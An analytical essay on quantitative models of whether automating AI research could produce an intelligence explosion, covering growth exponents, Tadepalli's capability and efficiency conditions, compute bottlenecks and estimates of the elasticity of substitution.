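D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is a standard S-shaped curve. With α at 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Another S-shaped curve could fit the data about as well and would space the models differently.

The essay on the y-axis treats the choice of curve as a minor problem because it hardly alters the overall picture. A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If models improved more slowly while new benchmarks covered narrower ranges of difficulty, scores could keep rising at the same pace. The method can distinguish slower progress from narrower benchmarks only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, it can only rank the models.

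### Roth's toy model

The computer scientist Aaron Roth once used a very simple model to ask whether self-improvement must lead to an explosion. Let R be all the AI research done so far and I the intelligence of the system doing it. Research accumulates at a speed equal to intelligence, and intelligence depends on the research done so far:

dR/dt = I and I = f(R)

If intelligence is proportional to accumulated research, R, both grow exponentially. If intelligence equals R^(2/3), it grows as the square of time, and if it equals the square root of R, it grows linearly. If it equals the logarithm of R, it is still below 17 after a million units of time. Any power of R above 1 leads to a singularity. Roth concluded that an exponential explosion requires AI research to be one of the rare tasks with no diminishing returns, and thought this unlikely.

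Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that proportional returns are not an extreme case. Roth had assumed that each breakthrough adds at most a fixed amount of intelligence, but Christiano found it more natural, and more common in practice, for a clever trick to add a fixed percentage. Under that assumption, I is an exponential function of R, and Roth's equations give dI/dt proportional to I², an exponent of 2. Suppose that the first breakthrough takes a year and each one makes the system 10% faster at research. The second then takes 1/1.1 years, the third takes 1/1.21 years, and an infinite number of breakthroughs would take 11 years in total. Roth agreed that percentage gains made strong feedback more plausible and admitted to having missed the point.

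Another reader objected that the analysis meant little because Roth had not defined a scale for intelligence. If I grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and either could be called intelligence.

That objection is only half right. Roth's first equation does define intelligence, as the amount of research a system does per unit of time, but it doesn't define a unit of research. Christiano's version is true by definition if a unit of research is whatever makes the system 10% better, and the proportional case is true by definition if a unit is whatever adds a fixed amount to its intelligence.

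Measuring research in years of work by a human researcher would settle this. I is then the number of human researchers that the AI can replace. If f(R) = R^a, the exponent a equals r, the returns to research with a fixed stock of hardware and no crowding. Roth's "no diminishing returns" then means that r is at least 1, and several of the estimates for software are above 1. These estimates are too imprecise to prove Roth wrong, but they don't suggest that such returns are rare.

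### Does intelligence lag behind its inputs?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more detailed case against an intelligence explosion, arguing that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. One piece of evidence is a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power applied had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require its inputs to grow faster than exponentially.

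Performance in chess and Go was measured by Elo rating, which is a logarithm of playing strength. Each doubling of computing speed multiplies Stockfish's strength by 1.77, so strength grows exponentially when computing power does. Strength does grow more slowly than computing power, as Thorstad claims, but it is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.82, and that kind of rescaling can't change whether a growth exponent is above or below 1. Other measures, such as scores with a maximum of 100%, must eventually grow more slowly than an exponential, however the underlying ability grows.

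Thorstad also appeals to an intuition, which depends on the units used. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which many readers will find absurd. That increase is 25 doublings. If each doubling added 99 Elo points in chess, the total gain would be about 2,500 points, which sounds reasonable. But the same gain multiplies playing strength by about 1.5 million, which sounds almost as absurd as Thorstad's figure.

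Thorstad invites opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and writes that nobody has. METR's time horizon, published the following year, is such a measure. But it can't settle the argument, because the logarithm of the horizon has grown roughly linearly and fits Thorstad's view just as well.

Thorstad also argues that believers in an intelligence explosion must show that a rise in intelligence, however they define it, brings a comparable rise in the ability to design AI. Changing the units of measurement cannot show this. The philosopher David Chalmers asserts that the two rise together, which he calls the "proportionality thesis", and supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a small difference in ability allowed Turing to invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single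 case from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but could not have designed a computer.

Whether Chalmers's thesis holds also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If each AI builds a successor 10% better than itself on scale A, the gains are proportional on A and the thesis is true. On a scale of log A, each successor adds the same fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the level already reached, so the thesis is false. Models built on software efficiency avoid this problem, but only by treating better research as if it were a larger amount of research.

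## Can more copies of an AI make up for missing abilities?

Research input in the Jones model is a single number, R. If better research counts as more research, a large enough group of weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It would mean, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same doubt applies to copies of an AI that lacks an ability the work requires.

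Forecasters often measure AI labour by the number of copies running. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can run many copies of an AI in parallel, but only if the copies have the necessary abilities. METR makes a similar distinction when it defines a task. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Debugging a complex system is harder to share out, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Extra copies would finish the maths problems sooner but might not speed up the debugging much.

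More copies of an AI can sometimes make up for missing abilities. If a computer can check the answers, it may find one good answer among a million poor ones. Much of AI research has no such check, or only a slow and expensive one.

### Research as many tasks

Tadepalli's model divides AI research into a large number of tasks that need one another, such as having ideas, writing code and interpreting results. The number of human researchers, L, is fixed, and so is the stock of chips that runs the AI, Z. Two quantities describe the AI:

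- capability, α, is the share of the tasks that it can do at all;
- efficiency, ν, is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

The total supply of AI labour, measured in human researchers, is X = νZ. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the remaining 1−α. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. Here σ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the scarcest task limits output, and more work on the other tasks does not raise it.

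If the company assigns people and AI in the best possible way, total research is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as α is no larger than X/(L+X). Above that level there is too little AI labour to cover everything the AI could do, so people take over some of its tasks and R is simply L + X.

When σ is one half, the formula simplifies to R = 1/(α²/X + (1−α)²/L). For a company with 100 human researchers, it gives the following amounts of research, where 100 is the amount they would do without AI.

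| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 100 people | AI labour worth 10,000 people | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 396 | 400 |
| 90% | 200 | 5,525 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 200 | 10,100 | 1,000,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour doesn't even double the research, and no number of copies can raise it above 400. The 100 people concentrate on the other half of the tasks, which doubles what they do on each. The abundance of AI work elsewhere makes up for part of the remaining shortage and doubles the total again. (If σ were 0, the second doubling would not happen and the limit would be 200.)

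The column for AI labour worth 100 people shows the opposite problem. An AI that can do 99% of the tasks adds no more research than one that can do half, because there is still only enough AI labour to replace 100 people.

### The two conditions

To close the feedback loop, Tadepalli makes capability and efficiency depend on the level of AI technology, A:

1 − α = A^(−μ) and ν = cA^η

A 1% rise in A shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by about μ% and raises efficiency by about η%.

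Total research is then subject to two limits. It can't exceed the total supply of labour, L + X, which in the end grows as A^η because the AI workforce dwarfs the fixed human one. It also can't exceed what people could support with unlimited AI labour, which is

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) = L × A^(μ/(1−σ))

In the long run, R follows whichever limit grows more slowly. If m is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ), R grows in proportion to A^m. Putting this into the Jones equation, dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β), gives a power law with the growth exponent

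p = 1 + λm − β

The exponent is above 1 only if λm is larger than β, and since m is the smaller of two numbers, both of them have to pass the test:

r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

If A is software efficiency, η is 1 and r_E equals λ/β, the ratio used in the usual test for a software intelligence explosion. That test is therefore the efficiency half of Tadepalli's test. Eth and Davidson needed only that half because they assumed AI that can do all the research, so no human tasks could slow it down. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate without end if their share shrinks fast enough.

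If efficiency improves quickly and capability slowly, AI work becomes almost free, but each project is still held up by the parts that only people can do, and those parts take up a growing share of the total effort. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If capability improves quickly and efficiency slowly, the company has AI that can do nearly everything but can't afford to run much of it. Each newly automated task takes AI labour away from the others. The AI workforce then grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of research, and a fixed human workforce would fall behind in the same way.

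Both ratios avoid the earlier problem with units. If we measured technology by the square root of A instead of A, then η, μ and β would all double, and the ratios would stay the same.

A single exponent reappears in the long run, but one fitted to earlier data could mislead. With λ = 0.7, β = 0.5, η = 1 and μ/(1−σ) = 0.5, p can come close to 1.2 while AI can do nearly every task and only the supply of AI labour limits research, and progress speeds up. Once AI labour is plentiful, the tasks that still need humans limit research, and p falls to 0.85. Data from the period of acceleration would not show the later slowdown.

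### From longer tasks to automated research

Tadepalli estimates both ratios by assuming steady growth, as others have done for λ/β. The estimate for efficiency, already described, is efficiency growth divided by staff growth, r_E = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

Calculating the capability ratio requires knowing how fast the human share of AI research is shrinking. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers this rate from METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Suppose an AI can do every task shorter than some length and none that is longer. The share of research it can do is then the share of working hours that researchers spend on tasks below that length. An AI with a longer horizon can do more of the work, but how much more depends on how researchers' hours are divided between short and long tasks.

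Tadepalli assumes that the long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining human work, 1 − 2^(−k). Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from the times people took on METR's tasks, so each doubling removes about 60%. If people still had to do 40% of the research when the horizon was one month, they would have to do 16% at two months and 6.5% at four.

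The human share therefore shrinks k times as fast as the horizon grows. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is a growth rate of 1.93 a year in natural logarithms. Only part of that growth came from software, and a software intelligence explosion has to proceed without new chips.

To separate the effects of software and training compute, Tadepalli uses an estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to measure how much the horizon rises with training compute alone, since models in the same family share the same training methods. They attributed the rest of the horizon's growth to better algorithms, which gave algorithmic progress of 1.27 a year in natural logarithms, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 3.61. Training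 compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, or 1.50 in the same units, so the software share is 1.27/(1.27 + 1.50), or 0.46.

With σ at 0.61, the capability ratio is

r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

(The rounded figures give 3.47.) Each doubling of cumulative research would divide the human share by 2.5 and raise the limit that people place on research about 11-fold. On these estimates, the margin is large for capability but almost zero for efficiency.

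### What the simulation found

The uncertainty is large enough to reverse either conclusion. When Tadepalli randomly varied six inputs, the 95% interval ran from 0.60 to 8.22 for r_C and from 0.45 to 2.52 for r_E. The median r_C was only 2.01 because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their central values than above.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
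| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The input ranges span the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from past rather than present AI development. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The median of the smaller ratio in each draw was 0.99, very close to the threshold.

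The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is firmer, since r_E was the smaller ratio in 80% of draws. The growth rate of laboratory staff doesn't affect this comparison, because it is in the denominator of both ratios.

Tadepalli also calculated how much knowing an input exactly would reduce, on average, the variance in whether an explosion occurs. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the variance, and knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from how the inputs combine. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

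### Is the capability condition as safe as it looks?

The estimate of k rests on very few long tasks. METR's suite has 96 suitable tasks with measured human times, of which 15 took more than four hours and the longest took 18.5. Tasks over four hours account for 74% of the total working time, and tasks over eight hours account for 37%. Moving the cutoff from four hours to eight removes half of the remaining work, while the fitted curve predicts 60%. If Tadepalli starts the fit at one hour instead of four, k drops to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. Combining that k with the horizon's slower growth over the whole period since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, would lower r_C to about 0.9.

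The conditions also describe what happens as technology improves without limit, so the Pareto pattern has to hold for projects that last months or years. If humans always had to do 1% of research, endless acceleration would be impossible. Whether that would matter in practice depends on σ. If σ is 0.61, people doing the last 1% could support up to 134,000 times as much research as they could do alone, but if σ is 0, they could support only 100 times as much. Nobody has measured σ for AI research. Tadepalli took 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy.

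Task length is also an imperfect guide to what an AI can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, and AI does worse on messy ones. Neither problem affects r_C if the errors stay constant, because the ratio uses only the horizon's growth rate. But if the tasks left for people are increasingly the messy ones, the human share will shrink more slowly than the horizon implies.

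Anthropic has begun to publish a more direct measure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* divides the company's AI research into 378 categories, weights them by staff time and rates how far AI has automated each one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's AI, Claude, led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

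If we treat this as Tadepalli's α, the human share fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, a rate of roughly 0.6 a year. Tadepalli's estimates of k and the horizon's growth imply a rate of about 2.5 a year. With the same software share as before, the Anthropic figures would put r_C at about 0.8. Six months of data from one company can't overturn the higher estimate, and the Pareto pattern is supposed to apply only to long tasks, which AI has barely reached. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the capability condition as settled.

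The Anthropic figures also show that α is hard to define. AI led or collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area. The share of tasks that AI "can do" could therefore be 0%, 26% or over 90%. With σ at 0.61, unlimited AI labour would multiply research by about 2 if the share were 26% and by more than 350 if it were 90%. Tadepalli's model also doesn't include AI that helps a person do a task better, though much of the current benefit seems to come from such help. According to Globaia's summary of METR's review of Anthropic, the recent speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers.

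### Quality inside a single task

Tadepalli's model doesn't let many students substitute for one Radford across tasks, but it still does within each task. Once an AI can do a task at all, the model treats doing it brilliantly as equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost. Tadepalli considers this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. It probably is for writing a routine test program, but the original problem returns when the task is choosing a research direction, because a thousand mediocre choices may be worth less than one good one.

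This could bias the forecast either way. If extra copies can't replace quality, the model overstates what cheaper AI would achieve. But an AI with far better judgement than any person might speed up research more than efficiency gains measured on old tasks would suggest. *AI 2027* gives superhuman research taste an important role, and Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by such taste.

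The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if those experiments are hard to replace, extra AI labour soon stops helping. Whitfill and colleagues, whose paper is the source of Tadepalli's software share, go further and assume that algorithmic progress depends only on computing power for experiments. Their model therefore rules out a software-only explosion. The share can be calculated without that assumption, but if the assumption is right, much past software progress happened only because laboratories kept buying chips, and both of Tadepalli's ratios are too high for a fixed stock of chips.

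### The missing data on efficiency

The most important input has some of the weakest evidence. Half of Tadepalli's efficiency figure rests on how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test fell. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured this decline between April 2024 and November 2025. To exclude changes in profit margins, it used open-weight models. Any company can download these models and sell access to them, so competition keeps prices near cost. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the price fell 3.22-fold a year.

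That result comes from 35 price observations, and its 90% interval runs from 1.54 to 6.75. It covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, which is sensible because a buyer would ignore the others. But when Gundlach and colleagues included all 72 observations of open-weight models, the factor was 0.85, meaning efficiency got slightly worse. Using that figure in Tadepalli's average would lower r_E from 1.07 to about 0.3.

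The same study also found that, across all models and before any correction for hardware, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. AI research probably needs abilities near the top of the range, so an average over all scores may understate the relevant gain. But some of the steep fall could reflect shrinking profit margins, which don't increase the number of AI researchers a company can run on its own chips.

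Tadepalli suggests that a government trying to prevent an explosion could target efficiency, because keeping r_E at or below 1 would rule one out in the model however fast capability improved. This would require lowering r_E by about 6% at the central estimate and by 60% at the upper end of Tadepalli's interval. At the lower end, no reduction would be needed.

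## What happens to the exponent when computing power is scarce?

A researcher usually has to train a language model to find out whether a new training method works. AI could propose far more methods, but every test uses chips, and the stock of chips is fixed in a software intelligence explosion. The formula p = 1 + λ − β leaves out this constraint because its only research input is labour.

Experiments already use most of the computing power that AI companies devote to research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of this computing power for final training runs and 90% for experiments, meaning any training that did not directly shape a public product.

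### Three ways to combine labour and experiments

Economists use production functions to describe how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The usual choice in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

R = [γE^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R is the research input of the Jones model, L is research labour and E is the computing power available for experiments. All three equal 1 today. The weight γ measures how much computing power matters at today's mix of inputs. Tadepalli used a function of the same family to combine human and AI tasks, but here it combines research labour with computing power.

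Suppose that AI labour grows without limit while E stays at 1. What happens to R depends on σ.

- If σ is above 1, labour can replace experiments. R ends up growing in proportion to L, and the growth exponent is still 1 + λ − β.
- If σ is exactly 1, the formula turns into R = E^γ L^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. Each 1% of extra labour always adds (1−γ)% to research, so p = 1 + (1−γ)λ − β.
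- If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and L^ρ shrinks towards zero. R can then never exceed γ^(1/ρ), and near that ceiling p falls to 1 − β.

In the last case, p is above 1 only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as technology improves. But then a fixed team of humans could produce an explosion without AI.

With equal weights (γ = 0.5), the function gives these amounts of research:

| AI labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
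|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,500 | 1,000 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 2 |

If ρ is −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83, and λ is 1, no number of AI researchers could make progress more than 32 times as fast as today. This limit is 0.5^(1/ρ), or 0.5^(−5). Crowding would lower it to about 11 times if λ is 0.7.

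### What the Cobb-Douglas case does to r

In the Cobb-Douglas case, p is above 1 only if (1−γ)r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill put γ, the weight of computing power, at about two thirds, based on its share of OpenAI's research budget, so the effective return is one third of r. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42, and the one based on OpenAI's staff and chips from 0.96 to 0.32. Even the top of the 90% interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

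The correction can turn a fast acceleration into a long slowdown. GovAI averages Ho and Whitfill's parameters across three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and ignores limits on computing power. Each doubling of software then takes 24% less time than the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, or nine doublings. With a compute weight of two thirds, p drops from 1.39 to 0.46, each doubling takes 46% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings take more than 23 years. (Neither figure includes the sudden jump in speed that automation might bring at the start.)

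Eth and Davidson halve their range for r, from 1–4 to 0.5–2, when hardware is fixed, which amounts to the same correction with a weight of one half. The weight can matter as much as r. If r is 1.89, the effective return is below 1 whenever computing power has a weight above 0.47. Computing power's share of a company's budget is a fair measure of that weight only if the company divides its money well. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues note, the share reflects what the company believes about the value of chips and staff.

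### Estimating σ from what companies buy

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that σ is 1. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first attempt to measure it for AI research, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They started from the fact that a company trying to do research cheaply will use more computing power per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to wages. In the model, σ is the strength of that response:

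ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

Here w is the wage and c is the price of a unit of computing power. If c falls by 1% relative to wages and σ is 2, the company uses about 2% more computing power per researcher, so computing takes up a larger share of its budget. If σ is 0.5, the company uses only 0.5% more, and the share shrinks.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites. For the price of computing, they used rental rates for the chips each company probably used.

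The regression gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, labour replaces computing power easily, and an explosion requires only that λ is larger than β.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As the largest models grow, a useful experiment may have to grow with them, because a method that works in a tiny model can fail in a huge one. They therefore replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

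N = x × (research computing power / training computing power)

The factor x allows for learning from smaller AI models. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and a software-only explosion would again require ideas to get easier to find.

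The same spending leads to opposite conclusions in the two versions. One uses the price of computing power, which fell sharply relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when one input can replace the other. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on something that is becoming more expensive probably can't replace it with something else.

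Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different data:

| Data | σ with computing power as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but a σ of 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. Taken literally, it would imply a high ceiling on research, about 300 times today's level with equal weights. The estimate's standard error is 0.10, so it is also compatible with a σ of 1.

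The second column has a more basic problem, which is that N never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. All the variation in experiments per employee therefore comes from staff numbers, and the regression cannot show how companies respond when they can run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over time.

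The first column has better data but a less convincing model. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed σ, but it lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. Whitfill and Wu have said they would choose the second version if they had to. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, which seems right given 27 data points and two contradictory estimates.

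### The case against a hard bottleneck

Before this study, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to a σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson calculated in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that, with equal weights, the manufacturing value would cap the speed of AI progress at about six times today's. The full range of economic estimates he had heard of gives caps between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

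Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not better or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that raising every researcher at a company from the level of the median employee to that of the best would make progress about six times as fast.

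Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms at first can't make good use of extra workers without extra equipment, but later invent methods that suit the new mix. For human firms this takes years or decades. Davidson thinks that AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks. (In principle they could even replace chips entirely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though nobody expects this to be practical.)

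Davidson's most important argument is that the fixed input isn't really fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it can also let them run more experiments. If a doubling of efficiency doubles both, then

F(2E, 2L) = 2F(E, L)

where F is the production function. Research input doubles whatever σ is, and p returns to 1 + λ − β. The bottleneck disappears because both inputs grow together.

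Davidson also considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because a company with unlimited expert labour could choose its experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, improve every part of its software and learn more from small models. Davidson therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

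Finally, Davidson argues that progress needs only one route that avoids large experiments, such as better tools built around a finished model or data that AI systems generate for their own training. In the production function, by contrast, experiments are an input to all research.

Davidson put the chance of a software explosion despite scarce computing power at 10–40%. He set a high threshold for an explosion, requiring effective training compute to grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

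### Do experiments have to grow with the frontier?

Critics reply that efficiency doesn't help if experiments have to stay close to the frontier. Suppose a useful test takes 1% of the computing power of the largest training run. When software improves, a company can train a better model on the same chips, but a test at 1% of that scale still uses as many chips as before, so the company can't run any more tests. It could avoid this for a while by making its models cheaper instead of more capable, but it would then gain more AI workers without making them smarter.

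Davidson answers that if near-frontier experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should already have slowed, and it has not. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of these experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. The lack of a slowdown is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and larger training runs made some innovations more valuable, as Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers. Neither of those gains from scale would continue on a fixed stock of chips.

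A team at the University of Chicago's XLab tested whether small experiments are enough. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team member describes their review of past work and some small-scale tests. They found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from smaller versions. This is a direct reply to Davidson, but it describes how people found those advances and doesn't rule out that better researchers could have found them with less computing power.

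GovAI describes the evidence as mixed for similar reasons. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and further research might improve those predictions. But small experiments may become less informative about what works in frontier models as those models grow.

The historical record is evidence against a low σ if the input is raw computing power. One reader of Davidson's essay estimated that the computing power available for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by only three or four. If σ were well below 1, progress would by now depend almost entirely on research labour and more chips would be nearly worthless, yet companies still pay enormous sums for them. Davidson found this persuasive, but noted that the argument is much weaker if the true input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which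 has not grown as much.

Davidson's main argument and the conflict between the two regressions therefore both depend on how the size of a useful experiment changes as models improve. Better software eases the shortage of chips if experiments can stay the same size, but if they have to grow in step with frontier models, a fixed stock of chips limits research however many AI researchers there are.

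### How the exponent changes along the way

Suppose the pessimists are right that software can't relieve the shortage. The effective exponent is then

p = 1 + λs − β

where s is the elasticity of research input with respect to labour:

s = (1−γ)L^ρ / (γE^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)

In the Cobb-Douglas case, s is constant. When σ is below 1, s falls as labour grows, and p falls with it. The example here uses equal weights, a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.2, so r is 3.5. Its σ is 0.83, at the lower end of Davidson's preferred range.

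| AI labour | s | Growth exponent p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.80 |

The acceleration stops once AI labour has grown about a hundredfold, but somebody who measured p correctly at the start would get 1.15 and, by treating it as a constant, predict a singularity. In general, with these weights, the acceleration stops when labour reaches (r − 1)^5 times its starting level. This multiple is 243 if r is 4, 32 if r is 3 and 1 if r is 2, so there is no acceleration if r is 2 or less.

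Full automation might pass that point immediately. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with a 900-fold increase in research labour. At a σ of 0.83, that would multiply research input by about 10 at once, but s would drop to 0.20, and progress would accelerate further only if r were above 4.9, which is higher than any of the central estimates for software. Progress would jump to a much higher speed and then slow down, without an explosion. The calculation counts faster thinking as extra labour, which Davidson would dispute, and assumes that the number of useful experiments stays fixed.

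Data from today's mix of inputs can't show which path lies ahead. When L and E are both 1, s equals 1−γ for every value of σ, so the exponent is the same whether or not there is a hard ceiling. Finding σ requires changing the proportions of the inputs, which Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiment with random computing budgets would do. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

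Doubling labour is probably too small a change to distinguish between values of σ. With equal weights, it multiplies research input by 1.46 if σ is 2, by 1.41 if σ is 1 and by 1.40 if σ is 0.83. No manager could estimate the effect that precisely. A hundredfold increase in labour would separate the three cases, multiplying research input by 30, 10 and 6 respectively, but a company could run that experiment only once AI researchers were good enough to replace human ones.

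## Can several measured elasticities replace the single exponent?

The growth exponent p can fall as chips become scarce or rise as AI takes over more research, so a correct estimate may be wrong within a year. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the separate effects that make up p, and remeasuring them as they change, instead of fitting one constant. By their provisional estimates, AI progress is not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way. The least certain estimate is how much research a more capable AI adds.

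### How to add up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a graph. An arrow runs from each input to whatever it helps produce, and the number on the arrow is an elasticity. In the baseline version, the number of researchers and the computing power for training stay fixed, and software efficiency affects the speed of its own improvement in two ways. Past progress directly makes the next improvement harder or easier to find. Better software also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research.

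The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it. The growth rate rises with efficiency only if the strengths of all the routes add up to more than 1. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises the speed of improvement by 0.5% directly. It also raises capability by 2%, and each 1% of extra capability raises the speed by 0.2%. The second route contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the total is 0.9, and the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If AI became more useful in research and the 0.2 rose to 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise.

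This total is the growth exponent p at one moment, so the method still ends by comparing a single number with 1. Because the elasticities can change, a total of 1.1 means only that the growth rate is rising now. But the graph shows which part would have to change to alter the answer. A shortage of chips or data weakens a particular arrow, and researchers could in principle detect that before progress as a whole slows down.

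*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a similar design. Its "recursive gain" is the effect of better AI on research productivity, which is counteracted by the rate at which progress gets harder. Both can vary with time and capability, and the measure of capability is explicitly local, not a universal scale of intelligence.

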